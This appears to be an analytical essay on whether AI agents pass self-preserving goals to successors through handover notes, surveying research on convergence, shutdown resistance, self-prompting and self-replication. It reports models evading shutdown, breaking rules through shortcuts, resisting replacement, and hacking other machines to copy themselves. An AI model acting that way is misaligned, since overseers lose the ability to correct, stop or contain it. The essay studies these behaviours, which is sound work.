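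Written notes can turn a temporary subgoal into a lasting one. Suppose that at each handover a third of the new agents monitor pumps, a third write reports and a third answer emails, whatever their predecessors did. If the subgoal is missing from the notes, pump monitors add it 90% of the time, email agents 10% of the time and report writers never, which averages to one in three. The notes again lose the subgoal at 30% of handovers, and no agent removes it deliberately. When the notes lose it, the new agent fails to add it back two-thirds of the time, so the subgoal disappears at 20% of the handovers from agents that had it (0.3 × ⅔). The share of agents with the subgoal therefore settles at 62.5%. Among report writers, 44% have it (0.7 × 62.5%), although none of them would have added it.

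These report writers have inherited an instruction without the reason for it. A successor that checks every line against its task would delete the instruction, and the share of report writers carrying it would fall to zero, but a successor that treats inherited text as standing orders might follow it even when its own task gives it no reason to. Cultural attraction needs only the subgoal to return at each handover, so it doesn't depend on which of these happens. The difference matters a great deal for predicting whether an agent will stop when its work is done, because only the second kind of successor has something close to a final goal.

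### How convergent are the goals?

The argument also depends on agents with many different tasks pursuing the same means, which several philosophers doubt. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes the claim that certain things, such as power, would help with a wide range of goals from the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue them. Bostrom treated the two as one. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. An agent with several goals can likewise decline a useful means that conflicts with one of them.

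More surprisingly, Gallow concludes that when Sia's desires are random and it has two options, it is exactly as likely to prefer either one, even if only one keeps it running. With three or more options, some biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance. An act with a certain outcome may be very good or very bad by Sia's standards, while an act with many possible outcomes averages good and bad. The certain act is therefore more likely to come out best, or worst. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, the probabilities of being chosen are 38%, 33% and 29%.

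Sia also tends to choose acts that allow more choices later. Suppose it can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for one of nine others. If it values all ten independently and in the same way on average, today's prize is its favourite one time in ten, so it waits nine times in ten. Gallow shows that this tendency, which resembles a preference for survival, can also lead Sia to risk death. If the safe option ends the game and Russian roulette offers further choices to survivors, Sia will probably play roulette. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

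Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem in 2021 that seems to support convergence. It models an agent's world as a network of states and considers the ways of shuffling the values the agent assigns to them. At least as many of the shuffled versions favour a move that keeps more states within reach as favour one that keeps fewer. Since shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, most versions favour avoiding it.

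Thorstad tests this reasoning by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can never leave, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most shuffled versions of an agent's values favour entering it. An intelligent agent would presumably see that Dreamland hardly differs from being off, but then we can learn little about how it regards shutdown by counting states. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the values it has, not on shuffled versions of them, and that training makes some values far more likely than others.

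The case for resources is stronger under certain conditions. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) divides the world into regions, each of which may contain resources. If an agent is indifferent to region h, and h's resources would let it achieve a better result elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal plan takes something from h. In the paper's simplest example, the agent wants to turn zeros into ones, and each change uses one unit of energy, which it can get by burning any bit. If it doesn't care about region h and there are enough zeros elsewhere, it burns all or nearly all of h.

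If the agent cares about h, the proof still holds as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most the agent could lose in h. The proof therefore doesn't imply that an agent that strongly values leaving another team's budget alone would take it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that self-preservation fits their model awkwardly because the agent is outside the world it acts on. They can represent its death only by adding states in which it can no longer act.

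These criticisms matter less for attraction than for the argument that AI will disempower humanity, which is Thorstad's and Gallow's main target. That argument needs agents to pursue power to an extreme degree, whereas an attractor needs only a slight bias toward a goal, repeated from one generation of agents to the next. But that bias must exist. If 5% of the successors to agents without a subgoal add it, and 10% of the successors to agents with it drop it because it conflicts with something else they value, the long-run share is only 33%. AI agents' desires also aren't random, since the agents are trained and do jobs that people give them, so the size and direction of the bias need to be measured.

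### Do language models protect themselves?

Researchers have tested whether language models try to keep running when no one has told them to. Thorstad's *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models had to solve a list of maths problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Between 88% and 95% of the time, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems.

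When the prompt told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that shutdown took priority over any other instruction reduced its rate to 2%. Google DeepMind's interpretability team then explained to three leading models exactly how to comply, and the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when the team told them that a more capable system would replace them. A model trying to save itself should have resisted more in that case, so the models probably resisted because they were trying to finish the problems or because the instructions were unclear.

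Rates are much lower in ordinary work with clear rules. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models seven tasks, such as finishing an analysis before a machine was due to shut down. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, which the rules usually forbade. Some shortcuts kept a machine running or gained resources, while others only helped complete the task. The models took the shortcut in 5.1% of 1,680 runs, and two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of these cases.

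The shortcut's usefulness made a large difference to how often models took it. The rate rose from 2% to 18% when the official procedure couldn't work. When the rules allowed the shortcut, the rate was 7.6 percentage points lower if the shortcut didn't help with the task. Telling an agent that it faced permanent termination had no clear effect. Means-end reasoning would produce this pattern, but the results concern rule-breaking shortcuts in general, and most of those had little to do with survival.

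*SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents respond when solving a problem threatens them. A simulated person asked an agent with software tools to deal with a problem, the agent found out that the solution would shut it down, replace it, restrict it or retrain it, and the person then left the decision to the agent. The basic scenarios deliberately put the agent under high pressure. For example, it might face permanent deletion, with nobody due to review what it did. Across 15 models, agents hesitated, objected or acted to prevent the outcome in 26.4% of 6,944 episodes. The rate was highest, at 69%, when they had to give up access or computing power.

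Of the agents that showed self-preservation, 37% cited their own fate as the reason, 30% cited the task and 19% cited other people. Stated reasons can be false, but changes to the scenario affected the different reasons separately. When the agent faced restriction instead of deletion, cases citing its own fate fell from 10% of all episodes to 3%, while cases citing the task stayed at 12%. When the work was less likely to fail without the agent, cases citing the task fell to about 6% and the others didn't change. The email agent with a reliable standby would behave in the same way.

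Some behavior that looks like self-preservation has little to do with the agent preserving itself. A coding agent asked to uninstall itself and delete its memory resisted in 10% of episodes, but in 54% when its memory held a clinic's only copy of some notes. Agents also opposed a budget cut at least as often when it would remove an ordinary tool (64%) as when it would remove the agent (51%).

One result counts against means-end reasoning as the cause. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models*, Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models the scores of an installed AI system and of a slightly better candidate to replace it. Each model judged the same case twice, once as the installed system and once as the candidate. They measured how often a model recommended keeping the installed system in the first role but replacing it in the second. This rate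 ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 without extended reasoning, and exceeded 40% for most models.

More reasoning lowered the rate, from 77% to 33% for one version of Qwen3. If models opposed their replacement because they had worked out that they needed to survive, more reasoning should have raised it. However, the models had no unfinished task that replacement would interrupt, so they had little basis for that conclusion. They may simply have argued for whichever role they had. The rate also fell when the prompt presented the successor as a continuation of the model itself, which fits Bostrom's remark that survival may matter less to an agent whose goals carry on in a copy.

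Differences between models are another difficulty. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, the rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 64% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude Haiku 5.5 had one of the highest rates while Claude Opus 5.5 had one of the lowest. All of these models can reason from ends to means, so if that ability were enough to create the attractor, their rates should be closer together. Training evidently affects how much weight a model gives to its own continuation compared with its instructions.

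The scenarios can also produce the behaviour. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) rates self-preservation only "weakly plausible" on the basis of two studies from 2024 and 2025. In one, a harmful act was the only way for the model to keep pursuing its goal, so it may have been solving the problem it was given. The newer tests offer more choices, but most still include a threat to the agent, whereas a successor reading incomplete notes may face none.

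None of these experiments tested whether a successor restores a subgoal that its predecessor's notes left out. *Instrumental Choices* came closest, with a task in which agents could leave unapproved notes for later sessions. That task and three others together produced only 13 of the 86 cases. A model that resists a shutdown it has just discovered might still write instructions for its successor without mentioning survival.

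## What do language models drift towards when they rewrite texts or their own instructions?

Transmission chains are closer to a handover than shutdown tests are, because each participant works from what the previous one produced. A bias too small to notice in one rewrite can add up over many. Researchers have run such chains with language models, let models edit their own system prompts, and left copies of one model talking to each other.

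### The telephone game

Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, tested six models that are now old, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3. A model received a text and one of three instructions: rephrase it without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new text, or continue it. Another copy of the same model then received the result with the same instruction, and so on, forming a chain of 50 steps. The researchers started with 20 texts written by people and ran five chains for each combination of text, model and instruction, 1,800 in total. Software measured each text's toxicity (rude or disrespectful language), positivity, length, and difficulty (the years of schooling a reader needs).

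Every text had exactly one successor, which ruled out selection. To find out whether the changes leaned towards a particular value, Perez and colleagues compared the first text in each chain with the last and fitted a straight line:

final value = I + s × initial value

The slope s measures how much of the original difference between texts is left at the end. They define the strength of the attractor as 1 − s. Its position is the value that the line leaves unchanged:

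position = I / (1 − s)

Suppose that, for difficulty, the intercept I is 9 and the slope s is 0.25. After 50 steps, a text that starts at 20 years of schooling ends at 14, and one that starts at 4 ends at 10. The attractor's position is 9 / 0.75 = 12, and its strength is 0.75 because the 50 steps remove three-quarters of each text's distance from 12. Another 50 steps should bring the two texts to 12.5 and 11.5.

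This measure describes only the average text. The Bayesian learners with two languages ended up with language A 70% of the time, whichever language their chain started with. If A counts as 1 and B as 0, the measure gives a perfect attractor at 0.7, although every learner is at either 0 or 1. The texts of the two Llama 3 models also split into two clusters, one more positive than the other, so a single position gives little information about either. The measure suits toxicity better, because the values quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero.

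Perez and colleagues found an attractor for every combination of model, instruction and property, but any slope between −1 and 1 counts as an attractor, so the differences in strength are more informative. Attraction was strongest when models continued a text, weaker when they took inspiration from it and weakest when they rephrased it. Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties. Both results held with 100 starting texts and with reworded instructions.

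The effect of the instruction fits the theory, since a model that has to invent more of a text relies more on its own dispositions. It also suggests that an agent told to write whatever its successor might need will change the instructions more than one told to pass them on unaltered. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) describes a telephone game in which the original instruction was to relay messages "as accurately as possible". It argues that this wording may itself have kept the content stable, and so warns against drawing conclusions about stability from chains in which agents are told to be accurate.

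The training that turns a model into an assistant affects these attractors. Perez and colleagues compared two assistant models with their base versions, which had only been trained to predict text. Assistant training strengthened the pull on toxicity and weakened the pull on difficulty. It also moved the end points towards shorter and more difficult texts. The end point for toxicity hardly moved, because the base versions already drifted towards inoffensive text. Perez and colleagues suggest this may be because developers filtered the training data.

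The first rewrite in a chain was often a poor predictor of the last. When the models took inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's first versions were less toxic than Llama 3 8B's, but by the ninth step Llama's were much less toxic than Mistral's. Someone who tested a model's handover notes only once could similarly misjudge the goals it would drift towards over many handovers.

Later studies found that a chain doesn't always settle on one text. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, describe earlier work in which repeated paraphrasing led to a cycle between two versions. Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, had models repeatedly rephrase sentences or translate them into another language and back. Some chains ended in a small set of recurring sentences, while others were still producing new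 ones when the experiment stopped. The outcome depended partly on the first sentence and partly on the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words.

These chains resemble the chains of Bayesian learners that return to their prior, a process that doesn't require exact Bayesian reasoning. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites evidence of it in learners trained by gradual numerical adjustment, as language models are. But a chain with a fixed instruction is simpler than a succession of working agents. A bookkeeping agent, for example, would face different accounts, and perhaps different instructions, every week. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) defends the simpler design by arguing that any pattern must then come from repeating one process, rather than from differences between agents or instructions.

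None of these experiments was about goals. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists chain studies of drifting texts, cooperation, invented languages and the knowledge that models pass on, but no study of how a goal changes. Stroganov's experiment comes closest, because a system prompt can contain aims as well as information.

### Models that write their own system prompts

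Stroganov gave each of six models tools for editing its own system prompt, which started empty. The model read the current prompt, drafted a new one and tested it in conversations with a copy of itself. It could then adopt the draft, leaving a message for the next version, or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Most runs could continue for up to 20 versions, but Stroganov extended one run with GPT-4o to 101.

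Each model did three runs under each of three instructions, for a total of 54 runs. The first instruction set no goal and included the sentence "What you do with these tools is entirely up to you." The second was for the model to make itself happier, and the third was for it to make itself better, whatever it took that to mean.

The models behaved very differently as editors:

| Model | Runs it chose to end | What happened to its prompts |
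|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Short lists of values, usually finished within three versions |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 9 | Also short, with one prompt cut down to eight words |
| Grok-4 | 6 of 9 | Growing lists of virtues, sometimes with one term added at a time |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 of 9 | Long and structured, up to 2,813 words |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 9 | A series of named personas, except when it had no assigned goal |
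| GPT-4o | 1 of 9 | Steady length, but much of the wording replaced each time |

Despite these differences, the models' prompts shared some values. Stroganov had a language model split the first and last prompts of every run into separate statements and label the values in them. Clarity, curiosity and honesty each appeared in at least five of every model's nine runs, and were already in the first version. Helpfulness reached five runs for every model except GPT-4o, where it appeared in four. Other values were less widely shared. For example, the Claude models and GPT-5.1 usually included admitting uncertainty, but the other three models hardly ever did.

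Stroganov also searched the 134 prompts that the models wrote without an assigned goal. None contained any of 14 terms such as "overthrow", "take over" and "power-seeking". Of another 23 terms, including "resist shutdown", "acquire resources" and the beginning of "self-preservation", only "exploit" and "persuade" appeared. "Exploit" was in lists of things to refuse, and "persuade" was in a line about using logic instead of moralising.

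None of the 134 prompts contained a recognisable line about survival, which is evidence against a strong, general tendency to write such goals into prompts. If each prompt independently had a 17% chance of gaining such a line, the rate at which the bookkeeping agents added one at handovers, finding none would be practically impossible. But the prompts are not independent, because they come from 18 runs in which later versions inherited text from earlier ones, and GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro wrote 81 of them. Even if 15% of all such runs produced a line about survival, there would be about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in 18 runs.

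A low rate could still matter over a longer period. Suppose that successors add "stay in operation" at 1% of handovers where it is missing and drop it at 0.2% of handovers where it is present. The goal's long-run share would be 83%, the same as for goal K without a copying advantage, and a population that started without the goal would get halfway to that share in fewer than 60 handovers. But even if successors added the goal at a rate of 1%, 134 independent handovers would include no additions about a quarter of the time. None of the 18 runs had more than 20 versions.

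A keyword search can also miss a goal phrased in different words. For example, "Keep the service available at all times" contains none of the terms on either list. The search also covered only the runs without an assigned goal. In one of the runs about happiness, GPT-5.1 described itself as a mind that "quietly, genuinely enjoys existing". A successor could more easily derive self-preservation from that sentence than from a line about clear writing, although enjoying existence is not the same as aiming to continue it. Stroganov found no value oriented towards seeking power under any of the three instructions.

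### How much of this is attraction?

The runs give some evidence that each model has its own attractor. Stroganov recorded which of 14 themes, such as honesty, care or playfulness, appeared in each final prompt. The overlap between two prompts is the number of themes they share divided by the number that appear in either. For example, if two prompts have eight themes each and share six, their overlap is 6/10, or 0.6.

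The overlap averaged 0.59 between two final prompts by the same model and 0.48 between two by different models. Stroganov shuffled the models' names 5,000 times to see what gaps chance would produce, and the actual gap was far outside that range. The gap is still small, equal to less than one shared theme for prompts with eight themes each. The overlap between prompts by the same model also varied widely. It averaged 0.77 for GPT-5.1 but only 0.28 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, partly because a prompt of eight words has little room for themes.

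These values were probably in the models before the editing began. Stroganov asked five of the six models, with no system prompt, what they valued and how they would describe themselves, then compared their answers with the prompts they had written. The sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, was no longer available. Each model's prompts were closer to its own answers than to the other models' answers, by margins ranging from 0.03 for Grok-4 to 0.17 for GPT-4o. A typical set of answers already mentioned 11 to 13 of the 14 themes, which left little room for larger margins.

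"Base values" in this comparison means the values of a fully trained assistant without special instructions. The comparison therefore can't separate what a model learned by predicting text from what it learned when its developer trained it to be an assistant. This may not matter much for the goals of AI agents, since agents have had both kinds of training, but a developer who wanted to move the attractor would need to know what each kind contributed to it.

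The design lacks an important test of attraction, which is whether chains with different starting points end up in the same place. The students who learned about coloured bars began with four different patterns, and most chains still ended with a rising line. All of Stroganov's runs began with an empty prompt, so they show what models write when they have no earlier text to work from. That kind of bias could introduce a goal into a population. But the runs don't show that a model would restore honesty to a prompt that recommended deceit, or remove "stay in operation" from one that contained it.

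In 22 of the 54 runs, a later version dropped at least one of four central themes (honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty) that the previous version had included. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro kept adding and removing themes at roughly the same rate, so the number of themes stayed about constant. Chains of Bayesian learners similarly keep switching languages after the overall share of each language has settled. In one run about happiness, Gemini kept returning to a few personas, such as the Weaver, the Gardener and the Prism, without settling on one. Each new persona criticised the last. The Gardener, for instance, objected that the Weaver's tapestry was dead and couldn't grow.

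The instruction also shifted what the models wrote, so it acted as an ecological factor. When models were asked to improve themselves, 99% of their prompts mentioned the user, on average across models. When the same models were asked to make themselves happier, only 31% did. A company that asked its agents to prepare successors for a long outage might see another shift, even if prompts written without a goal never mention outages.

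Some selection also took place within the runs. Claude Opus 4.5 discarded 72% of its drafts, whereas GPT-4o discarded fewer than 4%. Each adopted prompt still had only one successor, so both drafting and discarding count as transformation in the Price equation. But the bias of a model that discards many drafts comes from both what it drafts and what it keeps, so an agent that writes many drafts for its successor could have a strong bias even if most of those drafts were unbiased.

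### Two copies in conversation

Models also drift when two copies talk to each other without a task. Anthropic's 2025 system card for its model Claude Opus 4, a report on tests of the model, describes 200 such conversations of 30 turns each. The copies nearly always began to discuss consciousness and their own existence. They then thanked each other profusely, and most conversations ended in spiritual language, emojis or near silence. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, 96 times on average. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and wrote that it had not intentionally trained the model to behave this way.

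The model entered the same state within 50 turns in about 13% of automated safety tests, even though it had a specific task or role in each. In one test, Claude began with a plan for a hidden criminal network and ended with a few words about emptiness. An attractor can therefore pull a model away from its assigned goal, and this one led the model away from acquiring anything.

When the copies of Claude could end the conversation whenever they liked, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had talked about consciousness and thanked each other, but had not reached the spiritual stage. Having to continue with nothing left to do was evidently one factor of attraction, along with whatever disposition Claude had.

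Later experiments found end states in many other models, though not always the same one. In *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026) recorded 60-message conversations between copies of seven models. Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reached the blissful state in the first half of the conversation and stayed there. Grok 4.3, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly did not. Models from four companies therefore share this attractor, though the two Anthropic models differ.

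A newer model can also have a different attractor from its predecessors. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, part of an online summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists the most common topics in conversations between copies of the same model. The top topic was consciousness for Claude Sonnet 4 (about 72% of conversations), whether the models were merely performing for Claude Opus 4.6 (46%), and uncertainty for Mythos Preview (50%). According to *Section 7* of the summary, 55% of the Mythos Preview conversations ended in coherent loops of talk about the conversation itself, instead of in bliss or strings of emojis. If attraction towards goals works the same way, a company that upgrades its agents' model may change the goals they drift towards without editing their prompts.

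Where a conversation ends up seems to depend more on the model than on the opening line. A post on the AI Alignment Forum, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, reports that a model talking with a copy of itself reached roughly the same end state for five different invitations to talk freely. One pair of copies finished by repeatedly telling each other that climbing grades are local. Ko and Geiping had copies of the same model debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, and converted each message into a list of numbers representing its content and style. Conversations from different models began in the same region, but each model's end points were closer to one another than to those of any other model. Unlike Stroganov's runs, this experiment used different starting points, but it measured conversational style rather than values.

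Ko and Geiping also paired different models. On average, the partners' final messages were 24% closer together than when each model had debated a copy of itself. GPT-4.1 nano moved about two-thirds of the way towards its partner's usual end point, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved only about a quarter of the way. The earlier calculation with models A and B gave a long-run share of 50% because it assumed that both models' biases were equally strong. If one model changes its partners more than they change it, a mixed population could end up near that model's attractor.

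It isn't clear why these end states occur. Ko and Geiping discuss one explanation, that each copy repeats the other's tendencies in a slightly stronger form, so a mild interest in consciousness grows into rapture. Some of their own data fit this poorly, because when models discussed a topic without having to take sides, their stated opinions settled at a steady level instead of becoming more and more extreme. In the comments on *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, one of the post's authors suggests that a long, strange conversation may weaken the effect of the model's assistant training, so the base model's habits show through.

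A model can also reach an end state without aiming for it. Two copies that always end up talking about climbing grades presumably aren't aiming for that topic. A commenter on the same post gives the example of a person who is full but finishes a bowl of potato chips, because each chip leads naturally to the next, without ever having the goal of emptying the bowl.

Conversations also differ from handovers because both copies can see everything that came before, so they don't need to reconstruct anything. The copies are most like the stock-trading agents that inherited a full record of their predecessor's drift. Some of those agents returned to the original goal.

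### Would an instrumental goal have shown up?

The end states and shared values seem to reflect dispositions that the models acquired in training. None of them is a convergent instrumental goal, but the experiments gave such goals little opportunity to appear.

A pump monitor restores "stay in operation" because it can't finish a six-month job if it stops. A model that rephrases a story or writes a prompt for a general assistant finishes in a single step. Staying on afterwards wouldn't help it with the task, so means-end reasoning gives it no reason to mention staying on. Stroganov's 134 prompts are what we would expect if means-end reasoning were the only source of the goal. They are evidence against the simpler idea that models want to survive whatever their task and will write this down when free to.

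The models also had no competition for computing power and faced no threat of being switched off. In the tests of self-preserving behaviour, models resisted more often when the threatened loss would interfere with their work. A chain without such a threat can't test whether models would warn their successors about one.

What a model writes about its values may differ from what it does. Stroganov tested 20 of the changes GPT-4o made to its prompt when told to improve itself, ranging from the first version to the 96th. GPT-4o compared answers generated with the old and new prompts, without knowing which was which, and couldn't reliably tell any of the pairs apart. A prompt's wording can therefore change many times without a noticeable effect, and a count of goals in prompts might show drift that doesn't affect the agents' behaviour.

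*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports that models became more willing to approve a copy of themselves that would not help with the task when they were told only what they are, for example their weights or their lineage. Without such a description, they approved the copy only 15% of the time. None of the descriptions mentioned copying as a goal, so Stroganov's keyword search would have classified them as harmless. A self-written prompt that begins by telling the model what it is might have a similar effect, though nobody seems to have tested one.

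In one conversation experiment, Lopez-Sola and colleagues also tested later behaviour, by giving models their finished conversations to read and then sending them harmful requests. The models gave safe answers more often than before, and the increase was larger after conversations that had reached the blissful state. The effect may have little to do with bliss, because blissful and ordinary conversations came mostly from different models, and a conversation about arithmetic also made DeepSeek V4 Flash safer. But the experiment shows that text from an earlier conversation can change a model's later behaviour even when the text contains no instructions about that behaviour.

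These experiments can't compare attraction with selection, because they were designed so that every version left the same number of successors, which makes the selection term of the Price equation zero. Attraction towards honesty might be strong enough to persist even if dishonest agents were copied more often, or a 5% copying advantage might be enough to overcome it. The overlap figures don't show which is true, because they measure how similar the final prompts were, not how often a successor gained or lost a value.

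System prompts could drift towards both trained values and instrumental goals, since the same prompt can include "be honest" and "stay in operation". One would replace the other only where they conflict, as when an agent could keep running only by lying to its operators.

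## When would selection shape the goals of AI agents?

Selection could not act in the chain experiments, but companies that run agents for real work may copy some agents far more often than others. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) makes the best-known argument that such differences will determine AI systems' goals.

### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish AI

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will meet all three of Lewontin's conditions. They will vary because armies, companies and private users will adapt general models to their different purposes. Heredity, which he calls retention, requires only that each new agent resemble earlier ones. A developer can modify an old agent, an agent can design a similar one, and a new agent can imitate an old one. Even a model trained from scratch reuses earlier data and architectures.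 Agents will also differ in fitness, because some will spread more widely than others.

He then asks which traits would help an agent spread. Suppose one agent is easy to switch off, while another is so involved in a company's daily operations that removing it would cause trouble. The company is more likely to keep the second, which then serves as a model for later agents. Looser rules can also help an agent spread. An agent told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, so it will sometimes do better for its owner. Competitors then have to loosen their own agents' rules or lose business.

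Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning that they help an agent's information spread, often at the expense of others. The agent need not intend this. He expects the process to be fast, since several generations of AI could pass within minutes. He also expects people to have less say in what the next generation is like as companies and armies delegate more decisions to AI. He concludes that the most influential agents will probably be selfish even if some developers build altruistic ones, because the selfish agents will outcompete them.

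Retention is the weak point in Hendrycks's argument. He correctly cites the Price equation to show that selection doesn't require exact copying. But the equation also has a transformation term, which may be larger than the selection term when agents merely imitate or redesign one another. Meeting Lewontin's conditions therefore doesn't make selection the main cause of a change.

Hendrycks also relies on a second cause without separating it from the first. He writes that many agents will protect themselves because they can't achieve their goals unless they keep functioning. Such means-end reasoning could make self-preservation common even if every agent left exactly one successor.

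### Domesticated AI

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too. Dogs vary, puppies resemble their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. Most breeds became meek and obedient because breeders wanted them that way and often killed dogs that attacked people. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks uses a broad definition of natural selection to show that it will happen to AI, but then predicts its results from a narrower kind, blind selection, in which nobody is choosing.

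Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard house cats are only partly domesticated, since most choose their own mates. People decide which AI models to develop, release and discard, so AI systems are fully domesticated for now. A domesticated system can still be dangerous. An army might select AI for its ability to kill, much as some breeders have selected dogs for fighting.

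Two other features make AI development unlike standard natural selection. Designers who understand a system can replace large parts of it at once, whereas biological evolution mostly accumulates small changes. Designers also share improvements across lineages. Both practices weaken the connection between an agent's success and the traits of later agents, and would do so even if the designers were AI systems.

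Competition between companies does not necessarily change this. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators insist on it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI has a wider range of uses than aircraft and that engineers understand it less well. But breeders improved crops and animals for thousands of years without knowing what genes were.

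Domestication gives less protection against a trait that the breeder doesn't notice. Dog breeders can see which dogs bite, but a company that copies its most reliable bookkeeping agents sees only that they had few outages. It may not know that this was because their instructions included "stay in operation". The company would then be selecting for that goal unintentionally, which Darwin called unconscious selection. This can happen without the agents deceiving anyone, so they don't have to be selfish already.

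If AI systems began copying themselves without supervision, they would "go feral", like domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could then produce dominant, self-preserving agents, provided the copies varied and competed for many generations. However, they think intelligent agents might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection.

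Planning would weaken selection, but means-end reasoning could still lead agents to write "stay in operation" into their successors' instructions. Boudry and Friederich say at the outset that their paper doesn't cover instrumental convergence, so their reply concerns only goals that arise through selection. Cultural attraction would account for goals that arise through means-end reasoning, though Boudry doubts that there would be many. *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, a magazine version of his argument published in Quillette in May 2026, says that instrumental convergence depends on disputed assumptions about how thinking and motivation are connected.

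*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when agents direct their own evolution. In the Darwinian version of the model, each lineage keeps the same behaviour and the better-adapted lineages grow. In the Lamarckian version, individuals also learn and pass on what they have learned. In the agent-directed version, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, the agent-directed population adapts fastest and the Darwinian one slowest. But if the agents evaluate their variants by the wrong standard, testing more variants only brings them to the wrong behaviour sooner. Selection based on real outcomes can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

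Learning and searching change a lineage from within, so they count as transformation in the Price equation. A standard that all the agents share would be a factor of attraction. For example, if every bookkeeping agent judged drafts of its successor's instructions by how much uptime it expected them to produce, the instructions would move towards "stay in operation" even if uptime had no effect on how often anyone copied an agent.

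### How close is blind selection?

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels restarted the debate in 2026 with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the abstract in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, they distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment. They warn that AI development may be moving towards ecosystem scenarios. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights are public, so thousands of users influence which versions spread. Some platforms may favour agents that hold people's attention, and criminals may favour agents good at attacking computers.

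In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that selection by many independent breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers created crop varieties without a central plan, and breeders with different tastes have produced very different dogs. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry see the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, but Boudry argues that it also resembles breeding, because people chose the coding tests that largely decide which of its agents produce offspring.

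The two sides also disagree about how well domestication works on something intelligent. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry point out that farmers select animals for traits that don't make them harder to control, such as the taste of their milk, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. The comparison is not very reassuring, because a chess program doesn't write its successor's instructions or act outside the game.

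Boudry objects in *What Does AI Want?* that today's models lack a feedback loop between behaviour and reproduction, since whether a deployed model deceives someone successfully has no effect on how widely it spreads later. This seems right for a single conversation, but less so for a company's agents. If the company keeps copying the prompts of agents that perform well, their behaviour does affect how many successors they have, although people still choose which prompts to copy.

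Boudry nevertheless expects that somebody will eventually release self-replicating agents, by accident or on purpose. He also agrees that trying to destroy them would favour those best at escaping, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. He expects a long contest, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, and supports a ban on releasing such agents. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of certainty is no reason to postpone affordable measures against serious harm. The remaining dispute is largely about how near the danger is. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators can't settle this without measurable criteria for when a group of agents has become able to evolve.

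### Can agents reproduce without help?

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. The copy must include the weights, the code and the software needed to run them. In tests reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), models broke into other computers and installed working copies of themselves. The copies then did the same, in a chain of three steps.

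Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small model with public weights, succeeded 33% of the time, and the larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded 19%. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%, but both were installing Qwen's weights instead of their own. The earlier Opus 4 and GPT-5 had success rates of 6% and 0%. Models can therefore reproduce without help, and they have improved at it quickly, but three steps are very few for selection.

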